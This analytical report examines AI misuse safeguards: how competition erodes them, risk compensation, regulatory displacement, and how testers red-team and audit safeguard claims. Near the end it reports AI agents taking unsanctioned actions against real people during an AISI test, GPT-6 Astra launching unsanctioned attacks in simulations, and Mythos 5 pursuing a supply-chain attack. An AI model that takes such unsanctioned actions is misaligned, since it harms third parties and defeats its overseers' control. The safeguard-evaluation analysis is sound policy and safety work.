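OpenAI's conditions slow this process but don't rule it out. If a competitor's safeguards cost $58 to break, OpenAI's would still be more protective if they cost $100 to break. Lowering them to that level might not meaningfully raise the overall risk either, provided that the competitor's model is just as capable and attackers already know how to break it. OpenAI would still have to announce the change, which may be the most useful of the three conditions because customers and officials could object. A third company could then cite OpenAI to justify weakening its own safeguards. If the original competitor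 later repaired its model, the other two companies would no longer have an excuse for their weak safeguards, but the argument wouldn't require them to rebuild quickly.

So far, the evidence doesn't show such a collapse among the leading hosted models. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had far stronger safeguards than they needed to beat Grok 4.5, and xAI's later score from F5 Labs suggests it was catching up. Fear of bad publicity, customers' expectations and the risk of government action probably keep standards above the weakest competitor's. Williams and Freund worry, however, that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own written policies, although they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep.

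Still, if Anthropic alone withdrew a useful model even though GLM-5.3 could do the same harm, it would lose the benefits and prevent very little. This argument for keeping a model available only becomes dangerous when every developer relies on it, so the remedy has to apply to every developer, for example through a shared minimum that no company may lower by citing another company's model. Anthropic thinks that third parties with authority over all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations. The rules so far are less comprehensive. The Next Web reported that, as of August, the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk didn't cover open models.

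### Safeguards on the leading model buy time

While one model is well ahead of the others, an attacker who needs its full ability has no easier model to use instead. In the example with three models, only strengthening A affected the third attacker. The strongest reply to the weakest-model argument is that this situation recurs with each major advance, and that the leading model's safeguards give everyone else time to prepare before open models catch up.

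The UK institute similarly describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so an open model would match it between August and November if open models remained 4 to 7 months behind. The institute warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances and open developers might need longer to repeat them.

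How much time the safeguards give defenders depends on when they fail. If the developer's lead over other available models lasts six months and nobody finds a useful jailbreak, defenders get all six months. If a jailbreak spreads after one month, defenders get only that month before attackers have the same abilities, though quick repairs could recover some of the remaining time. A safeguard that people will eventually break can therefore still provide most of its benefit if it lasts until other models offer the same abilities.

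Six months is only useful to people who can act in that time. A software company with access to Mythos 5 can search its code and send out fixes within weeks. A hospital that runs old equipment may have neither the access nor the staff. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Six months is even less adequate for biology, where preparation could mean developing vaccines or changing how laboratories screen their orders.

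New models also keep arriving, and each one starts another period for defenders to prepare for its abilities while the period for the last one runs out. If a hospital needs a year to adapt to each advance but gets only six months, it will fall further behind even if all the safeguards on leading models hold.

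## Does partial protection reduce pressure for more?

The head start that a leading model's safeguards give defenders helps only if defenders use it. A hospital manager who believes that the best hacking models are locked down may put off replacing old equipment, and a legislator who believes the same may put off a bill. The manager's delay is risk compensation, in which the hospital takes a larger risk because it feels protected. In the legislator's case, the visible protection has lowered the demand for stronger rules, and the legislator takes no personal risk. The political worry about false assurance concerns legislators, but the best-known evidence comes from road safety and concerns people like the manager.

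### Car safety rules and the Peltzman effect

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without such devices.

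The economist Sam Peltzman thought the engineers had ignored how drivers would respond. In work that includes *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he modelled how the death rate had moved with factors such as income, speed and drinking before the rules, projected it forward, and found that the projection was about the same as the actual death rate. He was most confident in his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes. His national figures suggested that the devices saved some people inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased. He inferred that drivers had taken more risks because they were less likely to get hurt, a response economists now call the Peltzman effect.

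In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Peltzman could accept much of that, so the dispute is about deaths among people outside the cars. His totals couldn't show whether cars with the new equipment had hit the extra pedestrians. Any other cause of road deaths that his model left out would also have looked like an effect of the rules.

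Seat belt laws allow a better test, because US states passed them at different times and researchers can compare states with and without a law in the same year. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used annual data for every state from 1983 to 1997, including how many people wore belts. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside the car should rise with belt use. They found no significant rise.

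The laws were associated with 4% to 6% fewer deaths among occupants. This figure measures the effect of the laws rather than of wearing a belt, since a law saves nobody who already wore one or who ignores it. Cohen and Einav also found that belt use saved significantly fewer lives than the federal road safety agency's estimate implied. The shortfall could reflect compensation, with belted drivers crashing more often, or it could arise because careful drivers, who would have had fewer crashes anyway, were the first to obey a new law.

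*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson et al., 2023) reproduced the estimates and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states began letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. It also used a newer method that allows for a law's effect to vary between states and over time. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the replication as a success, with laws allowing such stops linked to 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths.

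Compensation does happen in some settings. A 2010 study of NASCAR racing by Pope and Tollison, which Econlib describes, found that as protection improved, accidents rose but serious injuries fell. Racing drivers win by taking risks, so they have good reason to use any extra protection to go faster. A commuter who drives more aggressively saves perhaps two minutes and still risks a repair bill, a fine and killing someone. Many commuters also don't know how their steering column is built, so it can't make them feel safer. This is probably why most later studies of ordinary drivers find that they offset only part of the protection, or none of it.

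### Building behind levees

Flood defences can produce a larger response. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, stops the small floods that used to come every few years. People then no longer expect flooding, and developers build on land they would once have avoided. Eventually a flood rises above the levee and does far more damage than it would have done to the fields and few houses that were there before. Geographers have discussed this "levee effect" since Gilbert White's work in the 1940s.

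People respond more strongly to levees than to seat belts for two reasons. Building on flat land near a river has large benefits, and levees prevent the minor floods that would have kept people wary. Someone who has lived behind a levee for 20 years may never have seen water in the street, whereas drivers still have near misses to remind them of the danger.

Official standards can add to the effect. In the United States, many buyers in a mapped flood zone must take out flood insurance to get a mortgage. That requirement generally doesn't apply behind a levee that officials have accredited as protecting against a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year. Yet the chance of at least one flood of that size or larger during a 30-year mortgage is about 26%. The accreditation may be accurate, but it lets buyers treat a reduced risk as one they can ignore. An AI developer's safety framework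 is similar in that a model becomes eligible for release once its safeguards meet a stated standard.

### How much extra exposure cancels a safeguard

The earlier break-even calculation for relaxed vigilance applies to cars and levees too. Let *e* again be the share of harm that a safeguard prevents, and suppose that exposure grows by a factor of 1 + *g*. Exposure is whatever the harm is proportional to, such as the number of houses behind a levee or the number of serious attempts to misuse a model. Harm rises only if

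(1 − *e*)(1 + *g*) > 1, which means *g* > *e*/(1 − *e*).

| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Harm rises only if exposure grows more than |
|---|---|
| 1/6 (the 1960s car devices, on the engineers' estimate) | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

The first row helps to explain how Peltzman's result could have been right for cars without holding in general. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, driving only had to become 20% more dangerous to cancel the gain. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one. A complete offset for the car devices would therefore be little evidence that the same would happen with a safeguard that prevents 90% of harm.

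The calculation looks worse when a developer overestimates *e*. Suppose a developer believes its safeguards prevent 99% of harm and decides to accept the same level of risk as before. It expands exposure a hundredfold, by admitting more users or offering a more dangerous model, and expects harm to stay at 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the safeguards really prevent 90%, harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10, ten times what it was before there were any safeguards. A more cautious developer with the same belief might expand exposure only tenfold and expect harm to fall by 90%, but with safeguards that prevent 90%, harm would not fall at all.

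In both cases the harm is ten times what the developer expected, because the safeguard blocks 90% of misuse rather than 99%, so 10% gets through instead of 1%.

The example also shows how risk compensation differs from false assurance. A racing driver who knows exactly how much a restraint helps and chooses to go faster is compensating, but has no false belief. The developer in the example has a false belief about how much its safeguard helps, so a decision meant to hold risk steady multiplies it.

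Partial protection can also lower average damage while making the worst case worse. If a levee prevents 90% of expected flood damage and the town behind it grows fivefold, average damage halves, but a flood that gets over the levee hits five times as many houses. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case, as most people do with biological weapons, could reasonably think the town was better off before the levee. An AI safeguard would have a similar effect if it made successful attacks rarer but encouraged the release of more capable models, which made those attacks more destructive.

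### When a mild measure displaces a stronger one

The second effect occurs when people see something being done and stop asking for more, even if nobody takes more risk. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to limit their own pollution. They ran experiments on voters, government officials and activists recruited with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that companies can use modest promises as a political strategy to avoid regulation.

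The finding about activists is the most surprising, because they follow the issue closely and presumably distrust companies more than most people do. They may have judged that fighting for a strict law was no longer worth the effort, which is reasonable if the voluntary programme works.

Other researchers ran six experiments, published in 2019, to test whether a mild government policy can have the same effect. The mild policy was a nudge, such as enrolling households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton or an expansion of social security. In some experiments, one group could adopt only the stronger policy, while another could adopt either policy, both or neither. In the others, everyone decided on both policies, but the order varied.

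| Participants | Stronger policy | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 800 online, half of them | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| The other half, with the costs spelled out | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% | No |
| 802 online | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% | Yes |
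| 1,208 online, half of them | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| The other half | Social security | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 641 public policy graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| The same graduates | Social security | 64% | 54% | No |
| 757 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

Support fell in all nine comparisons, by between 8 and 19 percentage points, though four of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. The study in the second row directly repeated the one in the first with about twice as many people, and the drop shrank from 15 points to 8. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

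A nudge about retirement savings left support for the carbon tax unchanged, which suggests that people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Asking about the tax first didn't lower support for the nudge either. Over half the policy graduates had held a job with some influence on public policy, and support also fell among them, although only 641 of the 4,455 graduates the researchers contacted completed the survey.

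Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the tax was then 72%, about the same as when people considered the tax first, and support for the nudge hardly changed. This comes close to directly demonstrating false assurance, because an exaggerated belief about a mild measure changed a decision and correcting the belief reversed the change. But false assurance doesn't explain the whole effect, since the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew that the tax was more effective. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody who picked the nudge had to defend the decision to voters or colleagues.

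In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) contrast the idea that company action makes a law seem unnecessary with the opposite hypothesis, that it increases support for one. They give sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs as examples of practices that companies have adopted. Support could increase because a company that has already paid for better practices shows that they are affordable, and it may want the law to impose the same cost on its competitors.

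A third possibility is that private action only postpones a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models companies, activists and a regulator over time, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Those savings may justify a delay when a problem develops slowly, but a year's delay in regulating AI spans several model releases.

### When lower demand is a mistake

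It can be right to want fewer rules once a safeguard exists. Suppose that unprotected use of a model would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that a proposed rule would halve whatever harm remains but impose a burden equivalent to 20 units. If the safeguards prevent 99% of the harm, 10 units remain and the rule would prevent 5, so officials should reject it. If the safeguards prevent only 90%, 100 units remain and the rule would prevent 50, so officials should adopt it. An official who believes 99% when the truth is 90% will therefore reject a rule whose benefit is two and a half times its burden, even though the official's reasoning is sound.

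A mild measure can also reduce harm overall even if it displaces a stronger one. Suppose a strong rule would prevent 99% of harm and has a 70% chance of passing. With no safeguard in the meantime, expected harm is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1, or about 31% of the original. Suppose a partial safeguard lowers the rule's chance to 55%, a drop as large as the one in the first nudge experiment. If the safeguard prevents 90% of harm when the rule fails, expected harm falls to 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.1, or about 5%. If it prevents only 20%, expected harm is about 37%, which is worse than with no safeguard.

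With these numbers, the safeguard has to prevent about a third of the harm to make up for the lost support. Green energy nudges could easily fall short of that. Good classifiers on a hosted model would probably prevent that share of the harm from amateurs, but perhaps not from expert groups.

### Do these findings carry over to AI?

AI developers resemble racing drivers more than commuters, since they can gain a great deal by releasing a stronger model sooner. This suggests that they will respond to extra protection by releasing models faster or taking more risks with them. But protection can only make people bolder if something was holding them back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that AI developers show much restraint, and points out that if they are already going at nearly full speed, greater risk-taking won't offset the benefits of safety work.

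The commenter's condition is useful, and Anthropic met it in April 2026 by withholding Mythos Preview. Its later decision to release Fable 5 was bolder and depended on protection.

Competition can also produce risky behaviour without any feeling of safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid better but exposed them to a private risk. They had no safeguard to trust, yet they chose it frequently in every version of the game, including the one in which that risk could reach 0.9. The participants weren't executives and the race was artificial, but the result is a reason not to assume that a company hurried because its classifiers made it feel safe, when it may have hurried because a rival was ahead.

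Drivers also bear more of the risk they create than developers do. A careless driver may die in the crash, which limits how much risk most drivers will accept. Most victims of a biological attack would have no connection with the company whose model helped the attacker. A developer's restraint therefore has to come from its own rules, its conscience, its reputation and the law, and a safeguard that satisfies the rules can remove much of that restraint.

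Developers also get far less feedback. Suppose safeguards that prevent 99% of harm would leave one catastrophic attack per century on average, and safeguards that prevent 90% would leave one per decade. The chance of five years without an attack would be about 95% in the first case and 61% in the second. A developer that believed its safeguards prevented 99% of harm when they prevented only 90% would therefore probably see no attack in those five years to correct the mistake.

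For regulators, the voluntary pollution programmes are the closest comparison, because companies also largely promise and run misuse safeguards themselves. The effect of those programmes was strongest when the whole industry took part, and AI companies have made joint promises too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Officials who knew only that the companies had signed could easily have concluded that the industry was dealing with the problem. A scorecard like this should weaken that impression among officials who read it.

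The carbon tax is a poorer comparison for AI regulation. People had a selfish reason to prefer the nudge, since the tax would have raised their bills. Rules for AI developers mostly cost the developers, so voters have less to gain from believing that existing safeguards are enough. Officials may have more to gain than voters if they fear that regulation will slow their country's AI industry.

Weak rules could also lower protection directly, without changing anyone's opinion. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. It finds that a weak safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the specialists, whereas suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can improve safety and performance together. This may be because a company that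 knows others must add protection later has less reason to add its own. However, the model is a simplified game, and nobody has shown that real companies respond this way.

### The evidence from AI itself

There appears to be no published experiment on whether a developer's misuse safeguards reduce support for regulating AI or make officials less vigilant. The nearest one is on a different subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a company whose largest model had come to have experiences of its own. Some were told that safeguards against painful experiences were in place, some that there were none, and some nothing about safeguards. The survey then measured support for the project, which isn't the same as willingness to leave it unregulated. Researchers could easily adapt the design by telling officials about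 a model's misuse safeguards, with or without an honest account of how testers broke them, and then asking which rules they would support.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. If safeguard claims increase trust, this is some indirect evidence that they also reduce support for restrictions. But the survey didn't test whether safeguard claims increase trust, and people who dislike regulation in general may also be quicker to trust companies.

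Public demand for AI rules is high even with partial safeguards in place. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and forced choices between two policies tend to make opinions look firmer than they are, but a survey experiment in seven countries also found a general preference for public governance of AI over self-regulation by companies. Demand might have been even higher without safeguards, or people might have worried less if developers had never announced that their models needed them.

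The suspension of Fable 5 is the most prominent real case, and at first sight it contradicts the worry that partial protection reliably pacifies regulators. After a reported jailbreak, the government intervened more harshly than it had against any competitor's model with weaker protection. In its statement that day, Anthropic used its safeguards to argue against the order, citing thousands of hours of red-teaming and objecting that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. The government did not withdraw the order that day.

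Trust in its classifiers doesn't seem to have led Anthropic to relax its other defences. It began to require that customer data from Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and said this had real drawbacks with customers. However, Anthropic also said it may examine a capability threshold in less detail where safeguards already keep risk low, which is some evidence on the other side.

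One case can't establish how regulators generally behave, and this one was unusual. Parts of the government reportedly wanted controls before the launch and already distrusted the company, so they may never have felt assured. A harsh reaction to a failure also doesn't show that people were vigilant beforehand, since those who trusted a safeguard completely may be the angriest when it fails. The demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass suggests that at least some officials had overestimated what safeguards can do, and in this case that mistake made them stricter.

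The settlement is a better example than the suspension of how partial protection could reduce pressure for more. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic added a classifier, and the same model was back on general sale on July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) described it that day as "an essentially locked-down version" of Mythos. If the jailbreak might also have worked on harder flaws, officials accepted a better safeguard instead of finding out whether it did.

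## How outsiders check a safeguard claim

To check Anthropic's claim, an outsider would have had to audit the safeguards by turning the claim into something testable, attacking the product, and working out what the result implies about risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), co-written by several staff members of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such a procedure. It sets out the argument that a hypothetical developer, whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, would need to show that the safeguards keep the risk low. In the example the developer runs the tests, but an outside auditor would repeat or check the same steps.

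### Setting up the test

The audit starts with the top claim, which in the example is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold *T* to the expected harm of a given kind, such as deaths per year. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten. The developer first has to convert a word such as "low" into a number. This step is weak because nobody has agreed on the number, and a developer that picks *T* after seeing the results can pass any audit. Without a number, an auditor can still test a narrower claim, such as Anthropic's list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't prevent.

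Next, the auditor defines the attacker. Clymer and colleagues choose someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer must then also show that the assistant adds little risk in other ways, such as by helping experts. That was a large assumption in 2025, and it is harder to defend now that Anthropic counts well-resourced groups among the attackers it worries about.

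Specialists then write a set of harmful requests representing what the attacker would need to ask. The choice of requests can decide the result, since Davies and his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Hacking has too many routes to harm for any list to cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to innocent work. Someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest, though an expert still has to judge whether that is true.

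Testers should attack the configuration that users will get, but this can be difficult. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Through the programming interface, flagged prompts were refused instead. A tester who missed the switch could easily credit one model with the other's behaviour. OpenAI avoids this problem in one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 by attacking the model without the full set of production safeguards. It discloses this, but the score covers only one layer of the product's protection.

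### Measuring the effort

In the example safety case, each red-teamer tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. The scores are used to plot a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent. The curve contains more information than a count of jailbreaks. If it stays flat for 30 hours and then rises sharply, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak, whereas a slow, steady climb suggests a series of narrow ones.

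The testers have several advantages over real attackers. They may take the requests in any order, they learn their score after each submission, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. They can search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for success, and they shouldn't own shares in the developer, since they would then profit from the launch and have a reason not to find anything. These arrangements should make the estimate of risk too high rather than too low. The main concern is the assumption that the testers are more skilled than the attackers. They are probably more skilled than the average novice, but novices can copy a jailbreak from somebody much better.

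Bans need a separate test because testers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening accounts, which would make the results erratic. In the main test, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to replace each account to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester would have lost ten accounts and each takes two days to replace, the developer adds 20 days. Testers can't legally use stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal would be, and their estimate is the least certain part of the figure.

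The same approach could cover monitoring if the test attacks are realistic. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on how the choice of attacks can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. Suppose testers get answers to 10 of 100 requests in 40 hours. A straight line implies that all 100 would take 400 hours. But if someone finds a universal jailbreak in the fiftieth hour, the remaining 90 answers might take only another day. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously after release, perhaps through a bug bounty, so the developer has to extrapolate less.

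### From effort to risk

Nobody can tell how many deaths a safeguard prevents just from knowing that it takes 400 hours to beat. Google DeepMind acknowledged this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published a month before the example safety case. The company proposed similar tests, with a red team that is separate from the people who build the safeguards and has extra advantages to make up for a real attacker's greater effort. It thought red-teaming could measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk".

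Clymer and colleagues try to relate the two with what they call an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year and *D* the average harm from a success. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds, and let *f*(*t*) describe how long attackers persist before giving up. The expected harm per year is then

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, which it compares with *T*. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since the definitions include a separate curve for that case.)

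The red team's results enter through the success curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests fulfilled, *Q* is how many a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. At five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, an attacker needs 60 days instead of 20.

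To illustrate the estimate, suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and each successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average. Suppose also that 80% of attackers give up after 60 days and the rest after 180 days.

| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | After 180 days | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.8 |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | 180 |
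| Safeguards that triple the time needed | 0.1% | 1% | 28 |
| Safeguards that double the time needed | 0.3% | 2% | 64 |

If *T* is 30 additional deaths per year, safeguards that triple the time pass, with about 25 deaths, and safeguards that double it fail, with about 61. If the red team needed twice as long to evade the safeguards as real attackers would, the developer would calculate about 25 deaths when the true number was about 61, and wrongly pass the safeguards.

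The numbers for *a*, *D* and the success curves come mostly from expert judgement, which is the weakest part of the argument. No experiment shows how many people will try to build a weapon next year, and if the true number of attempts is three times the estimate, the true risk is also three times the estimate. The model also treats this number as fixed, although a famous new AI model might lead more people to try. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, that the parameters are highly uncertain, and that developers should choose cautious values. So Google DeepMind's remark still seems fair. The model gives developers a way to relate effort to risk, but the answer depends on guesses. Its main use is to make those guesses visible, so that an outsider can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

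In the last step of the example, the developer releases the assistant only if the risk estimate is below *T*. It then keeps testing, and if it forecasts that the risk will exceed *T*, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices make progress slowly. A month would be far too slow for attacks that take days, which include much of the hacking risk at issue with Fable 5. The paper leaves such attacks as an open problem.

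### Who does the checking

Outside testers mostly do the middle part of this procedure. They attack the safeguards and report what they got, and the developer decides what this means for risk. Their positions differ a good deal:

| Tester | Access | Independence | Time allowed | Power to publish | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Deep, if the developer agrees | Government body that relies on voluntary access | From days to continuous work | Yes, but developers often report its safeguard findings | None |
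| CAISI (US) | Deep, if the developer agrees | Government body with growing White House involvement | Up to 30 days before other partners, under a voluntary scheme | Public reports on models paused since June 2026 | None itself, but the White House has intervened |
| Private testers | Set by the developer | Usually chosen and paid by the developer | Often days | Usually depends on the contract | None |
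| Bug bounty hunters | Usually the product or a test version | Paid by the developer for results | Often weeks or longer | Usually depends on the programme's rules | None |

Government testers can get extensive access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to unreleased safeguards, model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents on known weaknesses, and live classifier scores. The testers found a universal jailbreak serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. OpenAI began giving AISI similar access in May 2025, as ongoing work not tied to any one launch.

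This access depends on the developer's consent, which Anthropic did not give AISI for Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. This is overstated, given the government testing, but a developer that can refuse government testers has some of the control it has when it selects a vendor.

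In the United States, CAISI's reach has grown while its independence has become less certain. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, an executive order asked developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says CAISI has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could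 alter or mute the findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Politicians hold the power to delay a release, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed. Semafor reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. Neither intervention required a published test result, so officials can stop a release without showing that testers found a serious flaw, and a tester who finds one won't necessarily delay the release.

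### How a sound test can mislead

A short test may end while the testers are still improving their attack, as AISI's test of Fable 5 did, and someone summarizing the test can easily describe the unfinished attack as a failed one.

The tested version may also differ from the one people use. AISI never verified OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5, and much of the bounty work that Anthropic cited for Fable 5 was on an older model. Even a test of the right version goes out of date. Anthropic added a classifier when Fable 5 returned in July, so AISI's findings in the launch-day system card describe safeguards that have since changed. That change made the product stricter, but other changes can loosen safeguards. Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the model lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but otherwise blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. An auditor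 would have to check whether attackers could use the new permission to get help that the older safeguards blocked.

Testers who see unreleased safeguards presumably have to agree to keep them confidential, and the public rarely sees the exact terms. If a tester says nothing after a launch, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, ran out of time, or found something it may not discuss.

Developers can then choose which verdicts to publish. Suppose weak safeguards pass a short test 30% of the time and strong ones pass 80% of the time. A reader who starts out thinking weak and strong safeguards equally likely, sees a pass, and knows the result would have been published either way should be about 73% confident that the safeguards are strong. If the developer instead commissions four independent tests and quotes only a favourable one, weak safeguards will produce at least one pass 76% of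 the time. The reader should then be only about 57% confident, even if the quoted verdict is accurate.

### "Extraordinarily strong"

When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the model's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The sentence gives no attack times, number of requests, or comparison with other models. CAISI itself doesn't appear to have published the verdict, and as of November 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no separate post on Fable 5's safeguards.

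Anthropic probably didn't invent the verdict, since misquoting the agency that had just helped to clear its model would have been reckless. But the verdict is hard to interpret because, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's changes inadequate two weeks earlier. Both judgements could be right if the safeguards were far stronger than those of other products but still too weak for a model with Mythos-level abilities. Someone who read only Anthropic's sentence would have no reason to consider that possibility.

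CAISI was in a poor position to add anything. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report from June 9, the day Fable 5 launched, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. On June 30, the day Anthropic relayed the verdict, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing them (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July, AISI still published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on CAISI's draft guidance. Neither gives a verdict on an American developer's safeguards.

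Before the pause, it was normal for companies to relay testers' verdicts to the public. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published posts describing what government testers had found in their systems. NIST and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both referred readers to those posts. The companies were fairly frank about the flaws, but they decided what to include, and the testers' own notices contained nothing that readers could compare with the companies' accounts.

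AISI has shown that it can publish unwelcome findings about a named model. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But that finding was about the model's own conduct, and publishing it did not show attackers how to bypass a safeguard.

### Keeping methods secret and verdicts public

Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak helps attackers, and even a list of the topics a classifier handles badly shows them where to start. Giving testers access is also risky. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. During a routine cyber test at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an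 attack on a software supply chain. Each additional organisation with a dangerous model could have a similar breach or accident.

These are strong reasons to withhold techniques and limit who handles unprotected models, but much weaker reasons to withhold the test results. Attackers learn little from reading that experts got past a safeguard in two days, because they already assume that experts can. AISI's statement in the Fable 5 system card gave such a result without revealing the method, but the public saw it only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

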